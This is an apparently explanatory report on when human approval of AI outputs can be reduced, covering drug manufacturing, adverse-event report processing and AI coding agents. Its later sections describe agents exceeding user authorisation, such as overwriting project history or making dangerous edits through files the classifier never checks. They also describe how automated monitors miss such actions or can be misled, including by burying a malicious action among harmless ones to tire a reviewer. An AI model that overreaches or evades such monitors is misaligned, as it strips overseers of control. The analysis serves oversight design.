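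EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry associations and allots 55 minutes to human oversight and accountability. The associations' members know the practical problems best but also have an interest in looser rules. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session the day after the workshop.

Annex 22 was still a draft in early November, so its ban on generative AI is only a proposal. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending the final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. Manufacturers already have to follow the existing GMP rules on computer systems and batch release.

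### Why can a machine reject vials by itself?

The camera system in the Irish factory decides on 50,000 vials without anyone approving each decision. Confirming them all would take a person about 69 hours at five seconds per vial. Instead, the company establishes beforehand how well the system performs, and a person later decides whether the whole batch is fit for sale.

This works partly because the decision is narrow and testable. The company can send vials with known defects past the camera and count how many the system rejects. A judgement about why a filling line stopped is harder to test this way. The company can also set the system to reject doubtful vials, because rejecting a good vial costs little, while a missed crack could let in microbes and harm a patient.

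A system can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the most serious defects. Suppose 250 of the vials are defective, 240 with scratches on the glass and 10 with cracks. A system that removes all the scratched vials and five of the cracked ones has found 98% of the defects, but only half of the most serious ones. The PIC/S draft therefore provides for separate test groups, based for instance on the type and severity of defects, and allows different pass marks for each.

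It also suggests that a model could mark a result as undecided when its confidence is very low. If the model did this for 1% of the vials, a person could inspect those 500 in about 42 minutes. That person would be in the loop for those vials but would not see the other 49,500, including any cracked ones that the model had confidently accepted.

After deployment, the company has to watch for changes such as a failing lamp. The US rule on yield gives some protection, because the company must investigate any batch whose yield falls outside its limits. A camera that suddenly rejects a tenth of all vials would probably trigger an investigation, but one that stops rejecting any might not, since losing 250 fewer vials raises the yield by only half a percentage point. Running a few vials with known defects through the system at the start and end of each batch would be a more direct check.

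The Qualified Person can then consider the system's test results, the number of rejects and any faults during the run. If the camera failed halfway through, they could refuse to certify the batch until staff had inspected the vials again.

### Does someone have to read the whole batch record?

In review by exception, software checks the entries in an electronic batch record and shows the reviewer only those that are missing, outside their limits or otherwise unusual. The reviewer deals with these exceptions and then approves the whole record. A person is therefore in the loop for each record, but may not look at every entry in it.

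Suppose the antibiotic's record has 2,000 entries that take 10 seconds each to read, and 30 of them need another four minutes each. Reading everything and dealing with the exceptions takes about 7.6 hours, while dealing with only the exceptions takes two. But if the software also flags 70 harmless entries that take just as long to clear, the total rises to 6.7 hours, and the saving is less than an hour. Reviewers who see so many false alarms could also start to dismiss the real ones.

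Faster review doesn't necessarily mean earlier release. If the batch has to wait two weeks for a sterility test, saving a few hours of reading doesn't change the release date, unless reviewers have a backlog of records. The company still saves staff time, which it could spend on the deviations.

US regulation requires the quality unit to review "all" production and control records to determine whether production followed the approved procedures, but it doesn't prescribe how the unit must read each entry. A company could reasonably argue that it meets this requirement if validated software compares the records with the procedures and the quality unit reviews the result. It would need good evidence that the software finds every entry outside its limits, because no person would see an entry the software missed.

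Simple limits also miss some problems. If an operator enters exactly the same temperature every hour for twelve hours, each value may be acceptable, but the pattern suggests that nobody read the thermometer. Software with fixed rules can look for repeated values, but it is difficult for it to interpret handwritten or typed comments such as "valve sticking again", which have no numerical limit.

A language model could read the comments and flag the worrying ones. If the model determined which comments the quality unit saw, an error could directly affect whether a faulty batch went on sale, so this would probably be a critical use and the draft annex would rule it out. Using the model would be easier to defend if staff read every comment and the model only pointed out ones they might have missed, but then it wouldn't save them any reading.

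## Who decides on reports of harm from a medicine?

At many drug companies, a person still confirms each individual case safety report and makes the medical judgements in it, even when software drafts it. Experts at regulators then decide whether a pattern across many reports requires action. But software also filters messages before a record exists and groups duplicate records in databases, and people check far fewer of those decisions.

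### From the nurse's letter to the regulator

CIOMS divides report processing into collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment and submission to other databases. Suppose the nurse whose patient fainted after a first tablet adds that the patient was admitted to hospital overnight and also takes a medicine for high blood pressure. The table shows how a company could divide the work on this letter. CIOMS describes most of these uses of AI, many of them still experimental, but the division of decisions is an inference.

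| Step | What AI can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Find possible reports of harm in emails, articles and online posts, and translate them | Whether a doubtful message reports harm |
| Triage | Flag urgent cases and likely duplicates | What to handle first, and whether two reports describe the same patient |
| Data entry | Fill in the fields and suggest standard terms for the event and the medicines | Whether each field matches the letter |
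| Quality review | Point out gaps and contradictions, and draft questions to the nurse | Whether the record is complete enough |
| Medical assessment | Suggest how serious the event was and whether the medicine caused it | Both of these judgements |
| Submission | Black out personal details and send the file | Whether the record may go out |

In triage, staff check that the letter contains the minimum for a valid report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable sender, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. If the nurse hadn't named the tablet, the company would have to write back and ask.

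Even blacking out names can take medical knowledge. CIOMS gives the example of "AF", which could be someone's initials or stand for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. If a tool mistook the diagnosis for initials and removed it from the nurse's letter, the record would lose a possible explanation for the fainting. This is a practical problem because the FDA's new reporting system includes AI-based redaction.

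### How many reports arrive, and how fast must companies send them?

In 2025, the EU's database of suspected side effects, EudraVigilance, received nearly 1.8 million reports on medicines already on the market, or about 4,900 a day. EudraVigilance now holds over 31.2 million reports about nearly 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), since a case gets another report when new information comes in. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, but that figure includes reports on products such as cosmetics.

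The number of reports in the EU grew by only 0.5% in 2025, although companies often give rising volume as the reason to automate. The size of the workload, sudden peaks such as the one during Covid-19 vaccination, and the deadlines probably matter more than steady growth.

Under the EU's 2001 medicines directive, a company must report a serious suspected reaction anywhere in the world to EudraVigilance within 15 days of learning of it, and a non-serious one in the EU within 90 days. US regulations set a limit of 15 calendar days for reactions that are both serious and unexpected (not mentioned in the drug's labelling). Clinical trials have their own deadlines, which are shorter for the most serious cases. The 15 days include the time a letter spends waiting at each step, such as for a translator or a physician. Since December 2025, the EMA has automatically notified everyone who submits reports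 of how well they meet the deadlines.

The GPT-4 pilot gives a rough idea of the labour involved. CIOMS reports an estimated time saving of 39%, or about 20 minutes per case, which implies that a case takes about 51 minutes by hand. At that pace, processing 1.8 million reports would take about 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,400 people each working 180 six-hour days. Saving 20 minutes per report would free about 560 of them. The real figures could be quite different, because many reports only update an earlier one and others arrive with the fields already filled in.

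### Which steps need judgement?

A reviewer can find the patient's age and the dose in the letter. Deciding whether the event was serious means applying set criteria to such facts. A reaction is serious if, for example, it causes death, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay or leaves a lasting disability. The overnight admission therefore makes the fainting serious, even if the patient felt fine the next morning. If a model misses the sentence about the admission, the company may treat the case as non-serious and send the report up to 75 days late.

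It is harder to tell whether the tablet caused the fainting. The timing fits, but medicines for high blood pressure can also make people faint. An assessor would want to know whether the patient had fainted before, and whether it happened again after a second tablet. Under international guidelines, an unprompted report like the nurse's counts as a suspected reaction whatever the company thinks of the cause. If the company collected the report itself, for instance through a patient support programme, its view of the cause helps determine whether the case needs rapid reporting.

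CIOMS describes a model, published in 2022, that predicts whether medical experts would judge a drug to have caused an event in a solicited case. Its developers trained it on 50,000 cases from a company's database and tested it on 20,000 others. The model identified 90% of the drug–event pairs that the experts had judged causally related. Of all the pairs it classified as related, 77.8% were pairs that the experts had also judged related. So for every 1,000 pairs that the experts judged related, the model would miss 100 and add about 257 that they had judged unrelated.

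It is unclear how many of these disagreements are mistakes by the model, because experts are known to differ in their judgements of causality. The developers built the model around a decision tree that experienced drug safety physicians had helped validate, partly so that users could see reasons such as "the timing is plausible". A suggestion with reasons should be easier to challenge than a bare percentage, though CIOMS notes that the model remains hard to interpret.

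Researchers are now trying language models on the same task. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) develops a performance measure for tuning them. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) has several AI agents work on a case using retrieved documents.

### When does a pattern become a signal?

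A judgement about one patient doesn't settle whether the medicine is dangerous. The FDA warns that reports are unverified, don't establish that a product caused an event, and can't show how often a reaction occurs. Regulators therefore look for safety signals, meaning information about a possible reaction that warrants further investigation.

One common statistic for finding them is the proportional reporting ratio:

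share of this medicine's reports that mention the event ÷ share of other medicines' reports that mention it.

Suppose 12 of 400 reports on the new tablet mention fainting (3%), compared with 1% of reports on other medicines, a ratio of 3. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases. Niklas Norén, head of research at Uppsala Monitoring Centre, says in the centre's podcast *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1* that such a statistic becomes a simple form of AI when it directs assessors to particular cases.

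People then decide what the number means. In 2025 the EMA reviewed in detail 1,201 potential signals from EudraVigilance and other sources, such as the scientific literature. The EU's committee on medicine safety, the PRAC, assessed 60 confirmed signals, including some that national authorities had found. It can recommend measures such as a new warning for doctors and patients.

Experts have time for this kind of attention because confirmed signals are so few, roughly one for every 30,000 reports. But they can only work with what gets through the earlier steps. If the company never recorded the nurse's letter, the fainting would be missing from the ratio, and nobody at the EMA could tell.

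### What does CIOMS recommend?

CIOMS published its report on AI in pharmacovigilance on 4 December 2025. A group from regulators, companies and research organisations had worked on it since May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Forty-six organisations sent more than 1,000 comments on the draft (Durand, 2025, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*). The report is the most detailed consensus in the field so far, though it isn't law.

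CIOMS bases the amount of oversight on whether an error in the decision would have substantial adverse consequences for people, and on whether the AI runs unchecked or a person works with it. The examples in this table are inferences.

| | A person checks each output | The AI runs unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **An error would do little harm** | Drafting a letter that asks the nurse for more details | Leaving some duplicates in a list of cases |
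| **An error could do substantial harm** | Filling in whether the event was serious | Discarding messages that seem to report no harm |

The bottom right needs the strictest controls. The test's weak point is its second question, because a company could count its AI as checked when reviewers approve drafts without reading them. CIOMS partly addresses this by warning that human review doesn't guarantee accurate output and recommending that companies test how people and AI perform as a team. It adds that experience of such tests in pharmacovigilance is limited.

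The chapter on human oversight starts from the sensible principle that machines should do the work they do well and leave to experts what experts do better. CIOMS wants a person in full control of the final output when the AI performs worse than people, the case is ambiguous, or the risk is unacceptably high. A company that has nobody in or on the loop for a process should justify this with a risk assessment and take measures to reduce the risk.

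CIOMS suggests that companies may start by having people review a high proportion of the output, then reduce it as evidence of good performance builds up. If a tool that detects serious cases begins to miss some, people could review every case it has labelled non-serious, since that group must contain all the missed cases, until the company understands the problem. After a change to the system, checks should focus on what changed.

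CIOMS also points out that people miss very rare errors more easily than frequent ones, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. A more accurate model could therefore lead its reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a model's error rate falls from one case in 20 to one in 200, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 40% as a result. In 10,000 cases, the errors that get through drop from 100 to 30, so patients are still better off. But the reviewers catch only 20 errors instead of 400 for the same hours of work.

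The same chapter predicts that automation will reduce the size and experience of the pharmacovigilance workforce. That could make the recommendations harder to follow, because they rely on experienced people to challenge the AI's output.

### What have studies of safety reports measured?

CIOMS reports that in the GPT-4 pilot, the model's output matched the expected values in 85% to 100% of comparisons for cases from clinical studies and 60% to 100% for cases from patient support programmes. The range for cases from the literature was 67% to 100%, but there were too few of these cases for a proper statistical evaluation.

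The specialists corrected only 3.5% of the data points, but a record has about 69 fields. If each field had a 3.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only about 9% of records would be free of errors. The true share could be considerably higher, because real errors probably cluster in difficult cases. Still, a company that wants to file whole records without a check needs to know how many records are correct, and the accuracy per field can be a misleading guide to that.

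The translation project described by CIOMS has run for longer. The tool cut translation work by about 30% in Portuguese, its first language, and the company and its contractor then extended it to Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. Fewer than 10% of the translations now need a correction. Translators still check every translation, though the team is considering checking only samples.

Another study used GPT-4 to turn scientists' plain-language questions into queries for a safety database. When the model was given only the structure of the database, 8.3% of its queries passed the test. After the researchers added a document explaining how the company uses its data, 78.3% did. A query that runs but leaves out some cases is more dangerous than one that fails to run, because a scientist who gets a list of 40 fainting patients has no obvious reason to suspect that there should be 55.

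*Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, compared three language models with human staff at extracting up to 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The models and the people tended to make different kinds of mistakes. The researchers recommend that software catch mechanical errors and that people review the fields that depend on meaning. With the nurse's letter, software could reject an impossible date, and a person could decide whether "kept in overnight" means a hospital admission.

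This is more encouraging than Anthropic's experiment, in which testers stopped hardly any dangerous commands that the software had missed. But in the ultrasound study, people and models extracted data separately, and people may notice less when they approve a draft a model has already filled in. None of these studies planted errors in safety reports to measure how many the reviewers would catch. That would be the most useful next experiment, and a company could run it with a few hundred old cases.

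### Which errors never reach a reviewer?

If the model adds a dose of 50 milligrams that isn't in the nurse's letter, the reviewer can check the letter and delete the dose. If the model leaves out the blood pressure medicine, the error is harder to notice, but a reviewer who reads the whole letter can still find it. If software wrongly classifies the letter as reporting no harm and discards it, the reviewer sees neither the letter nor a draft, so even careful review can't correct the error.

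In Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast, Norén describes a similar imbalance in the removal of duplicate reports. A missed duplicate may only waste an assessor's time. Removing an important report by mistake may be unlikely, but the consequences can be far worse, because it could delay a signal or prevent anyone from finding it.

In the fainting example, suppose software labels six of the 12 reports as duplicates. That leaves six fainting reports among 394, and the ratio drops from 3 to about 1.5, below the usual threshold. The software has prevented a false alarm if the six really are copies, but it has hidden a possible danger if they describe six other patients.

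A cautious program would therefore remove only reports that are almost certainly copies, because missing a duplicate is better than removing a distinct report. In early tests, the regulator's program described by CIOMS found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in one set of reports and only 13% in another, but 95% and 100% of the pairs it flagged, respectively, were real duplicates. The developers later improved the program, which had screened more than 30 million reports by July 2025. CIOMS notes that the regulator did not yet have a solid plan for checking the program's quality in routine use, and that nobody had investigated how it affects the search for signals.

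Explaining away a report can have the same effect as deleting it. CIOMS describes a method for narrowing down possible signals for galcanezumab, a migraine medicine, by setting aside reports that also name another drug already known to cause the event. This reduced the cases needing manual assessment by an estimated 15% to 26%, depending on the comparison drug. A similar method could exclude the report about the nurse's patient because blood pressure medicines are known to cause fainting. Yet the two medicines together might cause fainting more often than either does alone, which a regulator would want to know.

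Reports of harm are rare among incoming messages, so testing screening software on a set with too many of them overstates how often its flags are correct. Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 report harm. Its software recognises 95% of these reports and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. Reviewers then get 5,900 messages, of which only 950, or 16%, report harm. In a test set where half the messages were reports, 95% of the flagged messages would have been real reports. CIOMS warns about this effect.

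The low share of real reports can also affect the reviewers. Norén recalls cases in which software flagged nearly every true duplicate along with masses of false ones. The people checking them got so tired or bored that they missed the real ones, so the process as a whole had low sensitivity.

The software in the example has discarded 94,100 messages, and 50 of them, or about one in 1,900, were real reports. Someone who reads 1,000 of the discarded messages has a 59% chance of finding no real reports. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 5,600 messages, which takes 47 hours at 30 seconds each.

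Planting known reports among the incoming messages would take less work. If the company adds 200 and the software discards ten, the company can estimate that the software loses about 5% of reports, without anyone reading thousands of irrelevant emails. The planted reports should include vague and oddly worded ones, which the software is most likely to miss. The company can also set the software to discard less, but reviewers will then see more false alarms.

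### Should a person still verify every case?

The argument for verifying everything is that pharmacovigilance looks for rare events. A new side effect may at first look like an ordinary complaint, and a checker who knows the medicine might notice a detail that the form has no field for. CIOMS's project description, *Working Group XIV*, warned that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could eliminate what humans in the loop contribute and weaken a system designed to collect data for judging causality in individual cases.

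Stockton and colleagues expect that more automation of recurring cases, once a model has proved reliable, would make it easier to handle growing workloads and sudden peaks. They also warn that reviewers can miss severe events, so keeping a person in the process isn't automatically the safe choice. Norén similarly points out that the alternative to AI is people who get hungry, bored and distracted, and argues that a fair test would also measure their errors under normal working conditions.

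Both sides have a point, but it matters who decides that a case is simple. If the model decides, the same mistake that makes it misread a letter can also make it skip the human review that would have caught the error. Conditions that software can check without interpreting text would be safer. For example, a case might skip human review only if it arrived on a structured form, concerned a medicine that has been on the market for years, and described a known, minor reaction with the box for hospital admission left unticked. The nurse's letter would fail several of these conditions.

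The required accuracy also depends on which fields matter. For 95% of records to be free of errors, a model filling in about 69 fields could get only about one in 1,350 wrong, again assuming independent errors. If only ten fields could affect a patient or a deadline, the limit would be about one in 195. A company could therefore stop checking fields such as the sender's profession long before it stopped checking the event, the medicines or the hospital stay. On present evidence, this seems easier to defend than letting whole cases through unchecked. The time saved might be best spent on discarded messages, which currently have the least protection.

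European regulators are preparing guidance on these questions. In May 2026 they launched a survey of regulators and companies on what it should cover, and early respondents rated human oversight the most critical topic, according to minutes published by the EMA. The guidance will be written as questions and answers so that regulators can add to it as they gain experience, and they plan to hold the public consultation in the second quarter of 2027. Industry representatives also want it to cover performance monitoring and what inspectors will expect to see, the EMA (2026) noted after a meeting in June. In the meantime, companies that drop a check must still meet existing pharmacovigilance rules, which apply whether a person or a model filled in the record.

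## When can approval of every output give way to exceptions, samples or automated review?

Asking people to approve fewer outputs can make a process safer if it leaves them more attention for the dangerous ones. A company can have people review only the outputs the software isn't confident about, have them check a random sample, or have a second AI system review the outputs instead. In each case, some outputs take effect without a person's approval, so the company needs evidence that fewer errors get through or that any additional errors do little harm.

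### Can fewer approvals be safer?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the approval of a coding agent's actions. A filter gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, each further review lowers the chance of stopping a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous action at the 45th review, and a 20% chance from the 65th.

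A filter that sends the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones through without review, while one that sends too many tires the reviewer, who then approves the dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
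| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation and follows from the reviewer fatigue Turan built into it. Turan did not measure how quickly real reviewers tire. The 125 actions were mostly hard cases, and Turan alone labelled which were dangerous. When three AI personas labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. Turan therefore claims only that the safest setting lies below full review, not that the percentages would hold elsewhere.

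The result also requires a filter that sorts better than chance. Suppose five of 125 requests are dangerous, spread evenly through the day, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. Under Turan's assumptions, a reviewer who saw every request would stop an average of 2.4 of the five. If a filter sent the reviewer only 25 requests, including four dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop all four. If the 25 included only two dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop just those two, fewer on average than if the company had sent everything.

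Real reviewers also miss a lot when fresh. Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. With reviewers like that, most of the dangerous outputs get through at any setting, and the quality of the filter can matter more than reviewer fatigue.

An attacker could exploit a filter that refers too many actions to the reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the filter referred 88% of routine actions, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. When the filter referred only 26%, the reviewer was not yet tired and stopped the attack.

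### How does software decide what to refer?

Under the simplest rule, set out in *GLiDE* (2026), the software acts on an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. Two figures describe the rule's performance: the share of outputs the software handles alone, and the share of those that are wrong.

To choose a threshold, a company also has to weigh the risk of the software accepting wrong outputs against that of it referring correct ones to a reviewer. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 records that the drug company's software drafts each day are wrong, and properly checking a record takes six minutes.

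| Confidence threshold | Records referred | Wrong records accepted unseen | Correct records referred | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 136 of 980 (14%) | 15 |
| 97% | 400 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 382 of 980 (39%) | 40 |

Approving every record would take 100 hours. If reviewers caught 60% of errors, they would stop 12 of the 20. At the 90% threshold they would see only 14 wrong records, so they would have to catch 86% of those to stop 12. That may be possible, because 9% of the referred records are wrong, compared with 2% of all records, and people notice errors more easily when errors are more common. Reviewers could also spend longer on each record. The company would still have to measure the new catch rate with planted errors, since a 60% catch rate on the referred records would stop only about eight.

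These calculations assume that the confidence scores are calibrated, so that, for example, answers with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) summarises research showing that the confidence language models state in words is generally too high. It also tests agreement among several predictors as an alternative signal.

Suppose the company accepts only records with at least 99% confidence, and 850 qualify. It would expect at most eight or nine errors among them. If records with such scores are right only 95% of the time, there are more than 40 errors, and reviewers won't notice because they never see these records.

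The company can test the threshold on past cases with known answers instead of relying on the stated scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure for this. For each possible threshold, the procedure counts the errors among the answers the software would have accepted, then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, which allows for luck in a small set of cases. The company uses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below its target error rate.

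The guarantee extends only to new cases that resemble the old ones. A threshold that works for doctors' letters in English may fail for translated letters from patients. The draft EU and PIC/S rules on AI in drug manufacturing would help companies check this by calling for systems to log the model's confidence for each result during testing, where applicable.

The decision to refer an output can depend on more than the software's confidence. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which evaluates ways to allocate a limited review budget, distinguishes an output's risk from the value of reviewing it. The software may have very low confidence in its reading of an illegible fax, but a reviewer who can't read the fax either adds nothing. Review is most useful when an error is likely or very harmful and the reviewer can recognise it. The drug company could therefore refer every record of a death or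 a hospital stay, regardless of confidence.

### How much can a sample prove?

If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%. So if a company checks 59 random outputs and all are correct, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below a lower limit takes far more checks.

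| Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Random checks needed, with no errors found | Time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 6 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 300 hours |

For the company with 1,000 records a day, 299 checks take less than a third of the time needed for one day's full review. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes as long as three days of full review, which may still be worthwhile if the company then no longer has to check every record.

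A system that is good enough can easily fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 correct outputs in a row is only 22%. A company can decide in advance to tolerate one error, but it then needs 473 checks to support the same conclusion.

The calculation also holds only if the checkers find every error in the sample. If they find only 39%, as the programmers did with silent defects, 299 apparently correct outputs rule out only error rates above about 2.6%. Checkers should therefore examine a sample more thoroughly than they could examine every output. A specialist could fill in each of the 299 records from scratch and compare it with the software's version, which would take about 150 hours at 30 minutes per record.

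A sample may also contain too few of the most serious cases. If only 15 of the 299 records concern a hospital stay and all 15 are correct, the company can rule out an error rate of 18% for such records, but not a rate of 10%. For this reason, the PIC/S draft says each subgroup of the test data should be large enough for adequate statistical confidence.

### Why can a sample come too late?

Suppose a software update makes 5% of records wrong, and the company checks 59 random records at the end of each day. It will probably notice the problem on the first day, but by then about 50 wrong records have entered the database, and the sample contains only about three of them. Staff can search for the rest and correct them, but they can't undo an email that the software has sent or a dose that a patient has taken.

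The company could instead hold each day's records until the sample passes, as drug manufacturers hold a batch of medicine until it is approved for release. This would stop many bad batches before they did harm, but it would delay every record, and records outside the sample would still take effect without a person's approval.

Late checks are especially harmful when later work depends on earlier output. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests from real software projects. The agents worked on the code left by their earlier attempts, and hidden tests checked whether each request had succeeded. On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with everything working.

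That figure alone is unsurprising, because an agent that gets 95% of separate requests right would complete 20 in a row without an error only 36% of the time. Better evidence comes from comparing the same requests from two starting points. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they built on a mistake that nobody had flagged than when they started from the human developers' code. They rarely repaired such mistakes later.

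When the researchers told an agent each time a request failed verification and let it try one repair, the average completion rate rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no longer at a disadvantage. If a person checks only every fifth change, the agent may have built four more changes on a faulty one by the time of the check. Cuadron and Gupta recommend checking work before building on it, which suggests choosing some checks by their position in the work and not only at random.

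A sample also describes only the outputs it was drawn from. If the supplier changes the model, or letters start arriving from another country, the old result no longer supports leaving outputs unchecked. The PIC/S draft would require manufacturers to fully justify any decision not to retest after such a change. A company could return to approving each output until it has results from a new sample.

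### How does automated review work in practice?

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with three tiers of rules and software, as Anthropic explains:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead without review. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has written.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.
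3. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the AI classifier, which allows or blocks each one before it runs.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if the first decision is to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway it toward approval. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

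In early tests, the quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded the user's authorisation, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the complete system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

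Each of those 52 actions was in the test because an employee had refused it or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

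The classifier's miss rate varied so much across later tests that a company can't assume a published rate will apply to its own work. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. After improvements, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12%, according to Anthropic. But *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because agents made some dangerous changes by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check.

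OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can change. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for each of the other 720. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them and denied seven. The first agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

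The sandbox spared human reviewers far more actions than the AI reviewer did, and its limits don't depend on anyone's judgement. The AI reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it, and that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Was there less harm under automated review?

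Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was less common in flagged auto-mode sessions (2.4%) than in flagged manual ones (6.3%), and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested. But the way Anthropic selected the sessions makes the result hard to interpret.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind was flagged. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions of each kind, and six of each kind contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Longer sessions with more commands could plausibly trigger more flags over minor matters.

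Users also chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for risky work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode more than halves serious harm. A randomised trial that counted harm in all sessions would resolve most of these doubts.

### Does an AI reviewer make the same mistakes?

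A second AI reviewer, like a second person confirming a face match, adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is a particular problem for models from the same family, because they share their design and training data.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models overlap. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

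number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The best single model roughly matched or beat the whole panel. The people often disagreed with each other, so some of these "errors" are debatable, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

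More recent models have similar problems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised type of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's high-confidence mistakes. This is a particular worry for referral by confidence, because a second AI system may also accept the errors the first never refers.

Review by a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather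 than from the mixture.

AI reviewers do much worse at judging whether code is correct than the classifier did at blocking dangerous commands. In a separate test by Cuadron and Gupta, ten models judged finished code, half of it wrong, and were right only 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous by itself, but code with a subtle fault may look fine until someone compares it with what the customer wanted.

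The author's description of a change can also mislead a reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers found 56.2% of bugs overall, and the best model found 75%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both presented it as correct. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from its classifier.

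Suppose a drafting model gets 20 records wrong, and a second model catches 80% of planted errors in a test. The company would expect four errors to remain. But if the second model would make the same mistake in ten of the 20 records, it misses those ten and catches only eight of the others, so 12 errors remain. The company should therefore test an AI reviewer on real errors by the model it will check, and give the reviewer the original letter, a written requirement or a test result to compare with the output.

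### When should a company drop the approval step?

Some approvals aren't the company's to drop. However accurate its software is, a manufacturer in the EU needs a Qualified Person to certify each batch of medicine. Where the company has a choice, it can estimate what each arrangement lets through:

expected harm per output = error rate × share of errors that get through × damage that remains after correction.

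This suggests the following rule:

1. Estimate the damage from an error, including damage to people outside the company, and how much of it somebody could undo. If an error could seriously harm a person or would be hard to reverse, start with approval of every output.
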